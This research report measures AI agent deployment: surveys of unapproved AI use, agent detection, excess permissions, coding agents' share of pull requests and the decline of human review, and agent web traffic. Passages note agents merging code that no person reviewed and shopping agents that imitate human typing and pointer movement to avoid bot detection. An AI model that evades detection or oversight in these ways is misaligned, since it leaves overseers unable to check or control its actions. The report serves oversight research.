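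Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) reports that in November 2025, more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had at least one active agent that they had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Agent Builder. The count comes from Microsoft's own records. An agent is active if it is in production and, within 28 days, a user engaged with it or it ran by itself at least once. A company with one agent that one person tried therefore counts as much as a company with thousands. The figure shows that the products have spread widely among large US companies, but it does not measure what the agents can access.

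Network monitoring can reveal tools that nobody registered, because most agents have to contact a model over the internet. Canale and Soulis note that it misses laptops outside the company's network, models that run on the laptop itself, and the identity of the program that opened an encrypted connection. Traffic may also pass through an intermediary with an unfamiliar name. An assistant hosted in its provider's cloud can read a finance manager's email without sending anything through the company's network. Even a correctly identified connection could belong to either a chatbot or an agent.

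Scans of employees' computers can separate the two more reliably. Canale and Soulis built a Windows program, Agent Detector, that looks for software that contacts a known AI service and also starts a shell. It also checks configuration files and installed programs. They tested it on 12 agents they had written themselves and on "behavioural twins", programs that do exactly what an agent does but contact a service that isn't AI. Simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most runs.

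In this small test on one computer, a single scan detected an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would miss such an agent about 4% of the time, so a count over a working day would be far more complete than one from a single scan. But the detector missed very short-lived agents and those running in a Linux environment inside Windows, and detecting an agent doesn't show what its user's accounts can access.

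The largest set of scans comes from the security vendor Snyk, whose *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. The scans directly record what is on work machines, which surveys and public download counts cannot do. But the sample includes early adopters of Snyk's product for securing coding agents, and an installed server may be approved, unused or both.

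There is little good evidence on how many companies keep an inventory of their agents. In an IBM study that Canale and Soulis cite, 37% of organisations that had had a data breach had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use. eSecurity Planet's *The Toolchain Is the Target* reports that 43% of organisations enforce a set of approved developer tools. Neither figure measures inventories, because a company can have a policy or a set of approved tools without knowing which agents are running.

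Snyk also estimates, using data from customers of its discovery software, that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI. Snyk treats what the software finds as the true total, and it sells the software to companies worried about AI that their security teams don't see.

### More access than the task needs

In the procurement example, the attacker exploits access that the agent never needed. The cyber agencies warn that organisations often grant such access, for example by letting a calendar bot see everyone's meetings or an email assistant write to any inbox. They don't estimate how often this happens. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders in industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities.

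The most detailed measurements are of ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers had granted to 789 applications with those the applications required. The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4, while the median application had 9 and needed 1. The averages differ so much partly because the researchers counted every permission covered by a wildcard, a single rule that can allow hundreds of actions. The median better represents a typical application, and it still shows a large excess.

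The researchers could use each application's code to infer what it needed. A comparable study of agents has to start from particular tasks. *SkillScope* (2026) did this for skills, which are written instructions that developers publish. Of 16,743 tasks, 7,033 (42%) led to actions beyond what the task required. Researchers generated these tasks to test the skills, so the 42% does not measure how often this happens with employees' everyday requests.

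Even when the task is known, there may be no single smallest set of permissions. Suppose one permission lets an assistant read every file, and another lets it read and edit the files in one folder. Either is enough to summarise a document in that folder. Which one is smaller depends on whether the company worries more about leaks or about unwanted changes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found real conflicts like this in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In one case, Microsoft's scale gave both permissions the same level. When a survey asks security managers whether their agents have "too much" access, each manager has to decide individually which risk matters more.

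### Why estimates of unapproved use run from 27% to 76%

Survey estimates of how many employees use AI tools without approval vary widely. Of the figures below, 1Password's is the lowest (Particle.news, *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*) and Resume Now's is the highest (HRD, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*). Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* covers the Lenovo survey, MarketingProfs covers the Cybernews survey, and Canale and Soulis cite the University of Melbourne and KPMG study.

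| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Used unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Microsoft, July–August 2025 | 1,725 data security leaders | Employees who have used unsanctioned AI agents | 29% |
| Lenovo, December 2025–January 2026 | 6,000 employees of organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in 12 countries | Use AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | One-fifth to one-third |
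| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | Employees who have used AI in ways that break their employer's policies | 44% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59% |
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Used AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

Much of the variation between surveys comes from differences in what they count. An employee may be allowed to use a tool she found herself, and may break the rules by pasting customer data into an approved one. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools, so "unapproved" often meant that the IT department had not signed off.

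Many employees cannot answer the question accurately because they don't know the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. At one software organisation, 59 of 65 respondents were unaware of the AI policy or unsure of its details, according to *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026).

Microsoft's 29% is the only figure in the table specifically about agents, but it is hard to interpret. Microsoft announced it as nearly one in three employees using unapproved agents, but it surveyed security leaders, who may have been estimating what their staff did or describing their own behaviour. Microsoft also sells software for finding and controlling such agents, and 1Password and Lenovo sell products to the IT departments that these surveys might alarm. The Melbourne and KPMG study has the largest sample and a university's backing, but its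 44% covers every kind of AI use that breaks a policy.

A headcount also gives every user equal weight. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools. If they connect those tools to their work accounts, a few of them could expose more data than hundreds of junior staff could, because senior accounts usually have access to more.

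### Too little adoption, too much authority

Unsanctioned use makes official counts of AI adoption too low. A business survey typically asks one person to answer for the whole firm, and that person can't report tools they don't know their colleagues use. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI.

Surveys show how far workers' use of AI can exceed adoption by their employers. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), most of them from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, report a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public employees. In the EU, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. In the UK, the figures were 55% and 36%. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and are probably keener on technology than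 their colleagues. Some may also have been unaware of systems their employer had adopted. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the EU gap of 46 percentage points.

The US Census Bureau's business survey shows a smaller gap of the same kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses. TinyFish reports that 14.4% of firms said AI was used both by the business and by workers for tasks, 2.5% only by the business, and 6.8% only by workers. Counting the last group would raise adoption from about 17% to 24%. These firms' workers weren't necessarily breaking any rule, and part of the gap arises because one question covered two weeks and the other six months. Somebody at the firm knew about the reported use, so any use that employees hide would be additional.

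The bias is smaller in comparisons between industries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of European workers who use AI and the share of businesses that do, across 303 combinations of industry and country. Business surveys can therefore rank industries fairly well even if they understate use. And once a firm has reported using AI, further unsanctioned use by any number of employees cannot change its answer.

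Surveys about "AI use" have the opposite fault as evidence about agents, because they also count chatbot use. The European survey behind that correlation covers "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", which describes a chatbot as well as an agent. Over 70% of the public employees who used generative AI used it to write emails. A chatbot that drafts an email has no authority, because a person still has to send it. Chatbot use can still do harm. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded source code to a chatbot.

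Suppose 590 of a company's 1,000 employees use unapproved AI tools, and one in ten of those users has connected a tool to a work account. Then 59 employees have unapproved tools that can act in the company's systems. Counting all 590 as agent users would overstate this tenfold, while a manager unaware of this use would report in the official survey of firms that the company doesn't use AI. These errors don't cancel out, because the first affects estimates of how much AI can do inside firms and the second affects estimates of how many firms use it. It would be more useful to ask employees which work accounts their tools can open and whether the tools can change anything without the employee's approval.

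### How far deployed agents run before a person steps in

Pan and colleagues asked people who build agents more specific questions. They received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025, but only 86 concerned systems in production or a pilot. Of the 60 respondents in this group who answered the question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

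The researchers, mostly from universities and IBM, recruited respondents through events, an online course and professional networks, so the sample was not random. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Companies including Amazon, Google and IBM helped to fund the work. The result is best read as describing fairly careful early deployments in late 2025.

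Interviews with 20 teams suggest why the runs were short. The teams struggled most with reliability, and 16 teams had set the order of the agent's steps in advance instead of letting it plan freely. One team's agent could write bug reports for engineers but not touch the live system. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before customers saw them.

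Agents could have broad access even when their runs were short. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. An agent can open a payroll file and email it to the wrong person in two steps. The cyber agencies' guidance, published the following May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Newer evidence, such as Anthropic's 2026 figures, is based on counts of tool calls or turns instead of agents. It can show much less supervision without contradicting the survey, because agents that run longer take more actions. If 68 of 100 agents take five steps between interventions, the other 32 take fifty, and all complete the same number of runs, those 32 agents account for 82% of all steps.

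## Software: how much code agents write and merge

Outsiders can see more of what agents do in software than in most office work, because programmers log every change and publish many of the logs. Estimates based on these records put the share of code that AI writes at between about a quarter and nine-tenths. The estimates measure different things, and many count proposed changes, but an agent's authority depends on who can accept those changes.

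### From a draft to a release

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to fix a fault in her company's checkout page. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual route from a draft to users:

1. Writing: the agent edits lines of code on a branch, a separate copy of the project.
2. Commit: it saves a group of related edits with a short description.
3. Pull request: it proposes adding its commits to the main version.
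4. Review: other programmers, or review software, inspect the proposal and may ask for changes.
5. Merge: somebody accepts the proposal, and the main version changes.
6. Release: the company packages the code as a new version.

An agent's code doesn't affect the company's customers until it is merged. An agent that writes a tenth of a company's code and merges its own work has more authority than one that writes all of the code but needs a person to merge it. At companies where merged code goes live automatically, an agent with permission to merge can change the running product.

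The share of code written by AI also depends on whether it is measured when pull requests are opened or when they are merged. Suppose that in one month, people at a company open 60 pull requests with 100 lines each, and agents open 40 with 200 lines each. The company merges 80% of the people's pull requests and half of the agents'.

| What the company counts | People | Agents | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
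| Pull requests opened | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Lines proposed | 6,000 | 8,000 | 57% |
| Pull requests merged | 48 | 20 | 29% |
| Lines merged | 4,800 | 4,000 | 45% |

The company could truthfully report any of these percentages, and none of them shows who approved the agents' 20 merges.

### GitHub's 40%

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. GitHub credits better models, more agent tools and the spread of agents that run in the cloud.

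GitHub counts pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect, however many lines they contain (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). This definition is narrower than "code written by AI". About 87% of these pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, so reviewers may have more to check.

People often finish pull requests that coding agents start. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 pull requests opened by four coding agents and found that agents wrote an average of 78.8% of the commits in each. Agents wrote every commit in 54.1% of them.

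GitHub treats its figure as a minimum because some agents escape detection. The published numbers imply that pull requests with no detected agent grew from about 90 million in March to roughly 160 million in September, which suggests that quite a few agents are missed. People may have worked faster or started new projects, but growth this large would be surprising without help from AI.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, an outside count, put agents' share lower, at 32.5% of sampled public pull requests through 27 September. Amplifying can count some agents exactly because they work through their own accounts, but it estimates others, including Claude Code and Codex, from the labels on their work. The count also covers only public projects, whereas GitHub's activity totals generally include private ones.

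Counting only the pull requests that disclose an agent's involvement can miss most of the agents' work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and networks, where a mistake can affect a whole company's systems. It identified 10,779 pull requests that disclosed the agent and 27,842 "silent" ones that did not. Together they made up about 16% of all the pull requests in the study, while the disclosed ones alone made up less than 5%.

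### Why estimates range from 27% to 90%

Google has said that AI generates 75% of its new code. A survey by DX, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, put AI's share of merged code at 27.4% in early 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. At the one software company it studied, the share of pull requests labelled as created by AI reached about 90%.

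| Source | What it counts | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | Merged code written by AI | Surveyed developers, early 2026 | 27.4% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests marked as an agent's | Sample of public GitHub, to 27 September 2026 | 32.5% |
| GitHub | Pull requests that a detected agent started | GitHub, September 2026 | Over 40% |
| Google | New code generated by AI | Google, 2026 | 75% |
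| He and colleagues | Pull requests the company labels as created by AI | One software company, by April 2026 | About 90% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from which developers they cover and when. Google builds AI models, and the company in He and colleagues' study pays for coding tools with no limit on use, while DX and GitHub cover many developers with less access or less interest. Timing matters almost as much, since GitHub's share more than doubled in the six months after March. The company's 90% also depends on its own labelling, which the researchers did not control. If its developers use the label whenever an agent helped, the figure includes work that people partly wrote.

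The difference between opening and merging explains less of the spread than the earlier example might suggest. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 71.48% of 33,596 agent pull requests in public projects were merged. That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which opened nearly two-thirds of the total; the rate for GitHub's Copilot was only 43.04%. In the study of infrastructure code, reviewers merged 78.9% of people's pull requests, 87.4% of silent agents' and 76.3% of disclosed agents'. When similar changes in the same project were compared, however, silent agents' success rate was 4 percentage points below people's, and disclosed agents' was about 10 points below. These gaps are too small to account for the difference between 75% and 27%.

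### Who approves the merge?

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, so people were evidently involved in changes they did not type. The remaining 12% were not necessarily merged without supervision, because an engineer can approve a change without helping to make it.

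In a vendor-sponsored survey by LeadDev, which publishes advice for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said that agents review their own code. Their teams may still require a person's approval, so the figure doesn't show how often code is merged on an agent's approval alone. It also doesn't show what share of code changes agents review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in public projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI alone reviewed most of the others. A person took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

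The low rate of human review mostly reflects which projects the agents worked on, rather than a collapse of oversight. In projects that had pull requests from both people and agents, a person helped review 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Many of these projects review few pull requests.

Even a recorded review can involve little scrutiny. About 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as human review, a category that includes "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". But a developer may also read a change closely and merge it without commenting, and some of the pull requests without a review were never merged.

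*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. Early users apparently merged agents' code unchecked and then became more careful. The paper also cites a study that found the opposite among individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

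The result also depends on how researchers classify the developer who gave the agent its task. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent review. Agents' work therefore receives more independent review than people's if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

It makes sense to count her when measuring agents' authority, because the agent still needed a person's agreement. But the company has lost a check against mistakes, because only one person now sees a change that two would once have seen.

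Even 14% would be many changes at GitHub's scale. If the 110 million pull requests from September were merged at the 71% rate, and 14% of those merges had no human review, agents would have made about 11 million unreviewed changes to software that month. This is only an illustration, since the rates come from older samples of public projects and much of GitHub's activity is private.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, 45.20% of those reviewed only by AI were merged, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. The AI tools' comments often gave developers little to act on. But people may also choose to review the more promising pull requests, so the gap doesn't show that AI reviewers are stricter.

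### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

If people have to deal with everything agents write, a large increase in code should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this by following more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records with confidential Microsoft data on the use of Copilot to find out when each developer adopted one of three kinds of tool:

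- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.
- A supervised agent edits and runs code while the developer watches.
- An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone and returns a pull request.

The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how their output changed. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the three effects to a developer's original output.

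| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

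The last column combines different groups of developers, because the autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and no single group became 17 times as prolific. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because agents tend to write wordy code. The decline from commits to releases is more informative, and it appears for both autocomplete and supervised agents. Autonomous agents are an exception at the pull request stage, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

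Demirer and colleagues checked whether developers adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who took up Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from being busy, the same effect would explain only about a fifth of the 109% increase with supervised agents.

The increase in releases is less certain. It was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of Copilot's supervised agent and Codex. Claude Code's users may already have been more skilled. The study covers public projects and developers who adopted agents by the end of 2025, before the surge that GitHub recorded in the summer of 2026.

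Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them.

### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra code is worthless without extra review. The study's results fit an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

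Suppose the amount of code arriving at a stage grows by a factor of A while human effort stays the same. The output of that stage then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is how strongly the stage depends on incoming code: 1% more code raises its output by θ%. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

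| Growth in incoming code | Growth in output, elasticity 0.25 | Growth in output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 3.16 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and any further increase in code adds at most another 5 percentage points. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. A tool that speeds up review could therefore raise final output more than another large improvement in writing code.

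The calculation assumes that people do not move their time from writing to reviewing, although Demirer and colleagues expect that they would. The model also treats AI output as worthless until a person has reviewed it, unless AI becomes good enough to need no review. In practice, companies can also merge code that still needs review without reviewing it. That would increase both the number of releases and the agents' authority, and the resulting faults in the product might appear only later.

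### Longer reviews at 700 companies

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found a similar bottleneck inside companies. It uses records from the analytics company Jellyfish that link programmers' code to the tasks it was meant to complete. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compares early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

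After a firm adopted agents, its programmers produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Review took 49% longer, according to Ars Technica's October report on the study. A larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed tasks whose code had gone live and, separately, completed projects or features. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount. Their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, but a smaller one remains possible. They also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden real growth, and found no sign that they had.

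These results are lower than Demirer and colleagues' partly because they describe whole firms, including employees who rarely used the tools. Newer data shows larger effects. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a November revision of the study, with data to August 2026. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by 13.7%, a result of borderline significance. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%.

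### A limit on agents, or the next control to go?

These studies can be read as showing that review still constrains agents. In the November revision, labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Although 79.1% of firms had AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing, and the number of reported bugs did not change significantly. If this is typical, agents can write much of a company's code without gaining much authority, because people send back code they don't like.

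The other reading is that companies are more likely to drop review than any other control because it limits their output. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These are projections from a model, but managers may want faster reviews even if they doubt the exact figures.

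At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

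Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests at this company that had a human review more than doubled, while the number without one grew roughly ninefold. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, about 890 had a human review and 110 did not. By April 2026, those 1,000 had grown to 3,100, of which about 2,100 had a human review and nearly 1,000 did not.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. An approval without comment doesn't show whether anyone read the change, and the same problem applies to the command prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always accept.

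Chen and Stratton's evidence is the better guide to the typical firm because it covers hundreds of firms. But as Woodruff points out, companies that pay to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most. An average can also hide a minority that has stopped checking. The company in He et al.'s study is only one case, and it has unusually generous access to AI, so it may show where other companies are heading or just the effect of an aggressive target.

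Common management statistics would not reveal a loss of human review. Woodruff observes that the time to approval falls both when people review faster and when a company lets a model approve another model's work. In He and colleagues' study, written human review nearly halved, but the share of changes merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that engineers later reversed stayed flat. Companies could track the loss of review by counting merges that no person approved separately from those that a person approved without comment. GitHub already stores the necessary records.

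## Web traffic: what network companies can see of agents

GitHub's records show who merged each change, but records of an agent's activity on the open web are scattered across thousands of unrelated sites. Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly see more of this activity than anyone else because they carry traffic between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages to speed up delivery and blocking attacks. They handle billions of automated requests a day, but very few of the requests they can identify come from agents acting on someone's behalf.

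### What a request contains

When a person or program requests a web page, the site's network company receives the request before the site does. Cloudflare's *HTTP requests*, part of the documentation for its public statistics service, Radar, explains that the company counts requests to the sites it serves and classes them as likely human or likely automated. A request contains the address of the page, the internet address it came from and a name that the sender chooses, but it does not show whether anybody is at the keyboard or what the sender intends to do with the page.

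Each company sees only its own customers' traffic. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. Companies that mostly protect shops and banks see a different mix of visitors from those that serve news sites.

### Four kinds of automated visitor

AI companies and their users send four kinds of automated traffic:

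- Training crawlers copy pages in bulk as material for training models.
- Search crawlers index pages so that a search engine or chatbot can find them later.
- Fetchers retrieve a page because a user has just asked a question that needs it.
- Agents log in, fill in forms, book or buy for a user.

Only agents take delegated action. A fetcher also works for a user, but all it does is read.

The table shows each kind's share of the AI traffic that three companies could recognise. The Cloudflare figures are from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which republishes data from Cloudflare Radar. The others are from Akamai's *Securing the Agentic Storefront* (2026) and *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection.

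| Kind of traffic | Cloudflare, July–September 2026 | Akamai, commerce sites, July–December 2025 | HUMAN Security, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 47.6% | 71.0% | 74% |
| Search indexing | 8.3% | 13.6% | 24%, including fetching |
| Fetching for a user | 3.7% | 14.8% | Included above |
| Agents that act | No separate category | At most 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Mixed purpose | 38.9% | No separate category | No separate category |

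Cloudflare's mixed category covers crawlers such as Google's, which collects pages for both search and AI. Reading on behalf of users is growing quickly. Search and user fetching together rose from 3.1% to 11.9% of AI crawler requests in a year, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

HUMAN Security reports that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, or nearly 80-fold, but from a very small base. Agents made up only about 0.6% of the year's AI traffic. Product and search pages accounted for 77% of their activity, account pages for 8.8%, login pages for 5% and checkout pages for 2.3%. The checkout figure is weak evidence for HUMAN Security's claim that agents now complete purchases without direct human involvement, because an agent can reach a checkout page without paying, and the user may have taken over at that point. If the 2.3% share held in December, when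 agents made up 1.7% of AI traffic, about 4 in every 10,000 AI requests that month were agents on checkout pages.

Agent traffic can also fall while AI traffic as a whole rises. Akamai (2026) saw this in nearly every industry after the big November sales of 2025. Akamai blames sites that don't give agents precise enough product details, but the end of the sales is a simpler explanation. These figures predate Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, so agents' share is probably higher now.

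### How a site works out who is calling

The simplest way to identify a bot is to read the name in its request. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot. But any program can use any name. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, reports that the largest "AI crawler" on the author's site was a program searching for passwords and keys while using a nonprofit's name. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. Most bots don't identify themselves as bots. In June 2026, 78.6% of bot requests on Cloudflare's network were labeled as coming from the Chrome browser, compared with 68.3% of requests from people.

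A site can check the name a bot gives against the IP address it connects from. Some operators publish the address ranges their bots use, or let a site look up which domain an address belongs to (a reverse DNS check), so an impostor connecting from another address fails the check. Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots, which its staff approve by hand, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. These checks work only for operators that cooperate. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) reports that the company could verify the source of only 1% of bot requests.

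Signed requests offer stronger proof of who operates a bot. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, an operator creates a pair of digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its bot uses the secret key to sign each request, and the site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor cannot produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key. The method still works if the bot moves to a new IP address.

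A valid signature identifies the operator, but not which user the agent works for or what that user has allowed. Akamai expects shopping by agents to spread only where merchants can check both, and points to schemes such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Skyfire's Know Your Agent.

For everything else, network companies have to judge by behaviour. A program may open pages faster than anyone could read them, or leave out technical details that a real browser sends. Timing also helps. Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT's fetcher rose and fell with people's daily routines, while those from training crawlers followed no daily pattern. But such detection makes mistakes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7% to 15%.

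These figures depend heavily on inference, so they can change when the classification rules change, even if the traffic does not. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of Cloudflare's traffic rose by about two percentage points in a single day in each of the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, because bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to have changed their behaviour on the same day. Cloudflare also relabelled some past crawling from search to training, which raised training's share for August from 40.2% to 48.3%.

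### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent that runs in its maker's data centre sends requests from a recognisable address and can sign them. An agent built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, can work from the user's laptop. Its requests travel over the user's home connection, under the browser's usual name, and carry the cookies that keep the user signed in to their bank. The bank may receive exactly the same request as if the user had clicked the button. Browser-control tools can produce the same effect. Pointer movements and typing patterns might still reveal the agent, but in a guest column in Akamai's report, the retail security organisation RH-ISAC warns that shopping agents now imitate how humans move the pointer and type.

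Some of the traffic network companies class as human must therefore come from agents, though nobody knows how much. HUMAN Security found that agentic browsers grew faster in 2025 than other kinds of agent. In its data for the year, Comet and ChatGPT Agent together produced about 0.6% of AI traffic, roughly as much as the entire agent category. The category seems to consist mostly of products that detection software can recognise by name, so its size is best treated as a minimum.

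### Do bots outnumber people?

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots were making 57.5% of requests online, more than people for the first time. *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he attributed the change to AI agents.

Affiverse points out that the chart behind this figure counts only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. Bots made 34.8% of all requests on Cloudflare's network that month. The two figures differ because a person's browser also requests the page's images, fonts and scripts, while a crawler may request only the HTML.

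On a hypothetical site, people open 430 pages in 100 visits, and their browsers make ten requests per page. Ten bots visit once each, open 570 pages in total and make four requests per page.

| What the site counts | People | Bots | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 430 | 570 | 57% |
| All requests | 4,300 | 2,280 | 35% |
| Visits | 100 | 10 | 9% |

All three percentages describe the same day on the same site. Published figures vary because the same traffic can produce different percentages, and because companies protect different sites. The table adds two figures from Fastly and one from the security company Thales. According to TechnologyChecker, the Thales figure measures traffic to the applications Thales defends.

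| Company | What it counts | When | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | All requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Fastly | All requests | January 2026 | 49% |
| Fastly | Requests passed on to the site's own server | January 2026 | 60% |
| Thales | Traffic to applications it protects | 2025 | 53% |

The bot share also varies by country. Over most of September 2026, bots made 51.8% of all requests from the United States on Cloudflare's network, although people made far more requests than bots worldwide. In June, the bot share was 76.6% in Singapore, a data-centre hub, and 11.8% in Mexico. These differences partly reflect where companies rent servers.

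Bots do request more pages than people, but they already did before June, and agents probably did not cause the crossover. PPC Land reports from Cloudflare's review of 2025 that people made 43.5% of HTML requests that year, bots unrelated to AI 47.9%, Google's crawler 4.5% and AI bots 4.2%. Thales dates the crossover to 2023. flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* is right that Prince's figure leaves out most requests and that agents are a tiny category, but it offers no evidence that he meant to deceive anyone. Bots' share of all requests on Cloudflare's network rose from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later.

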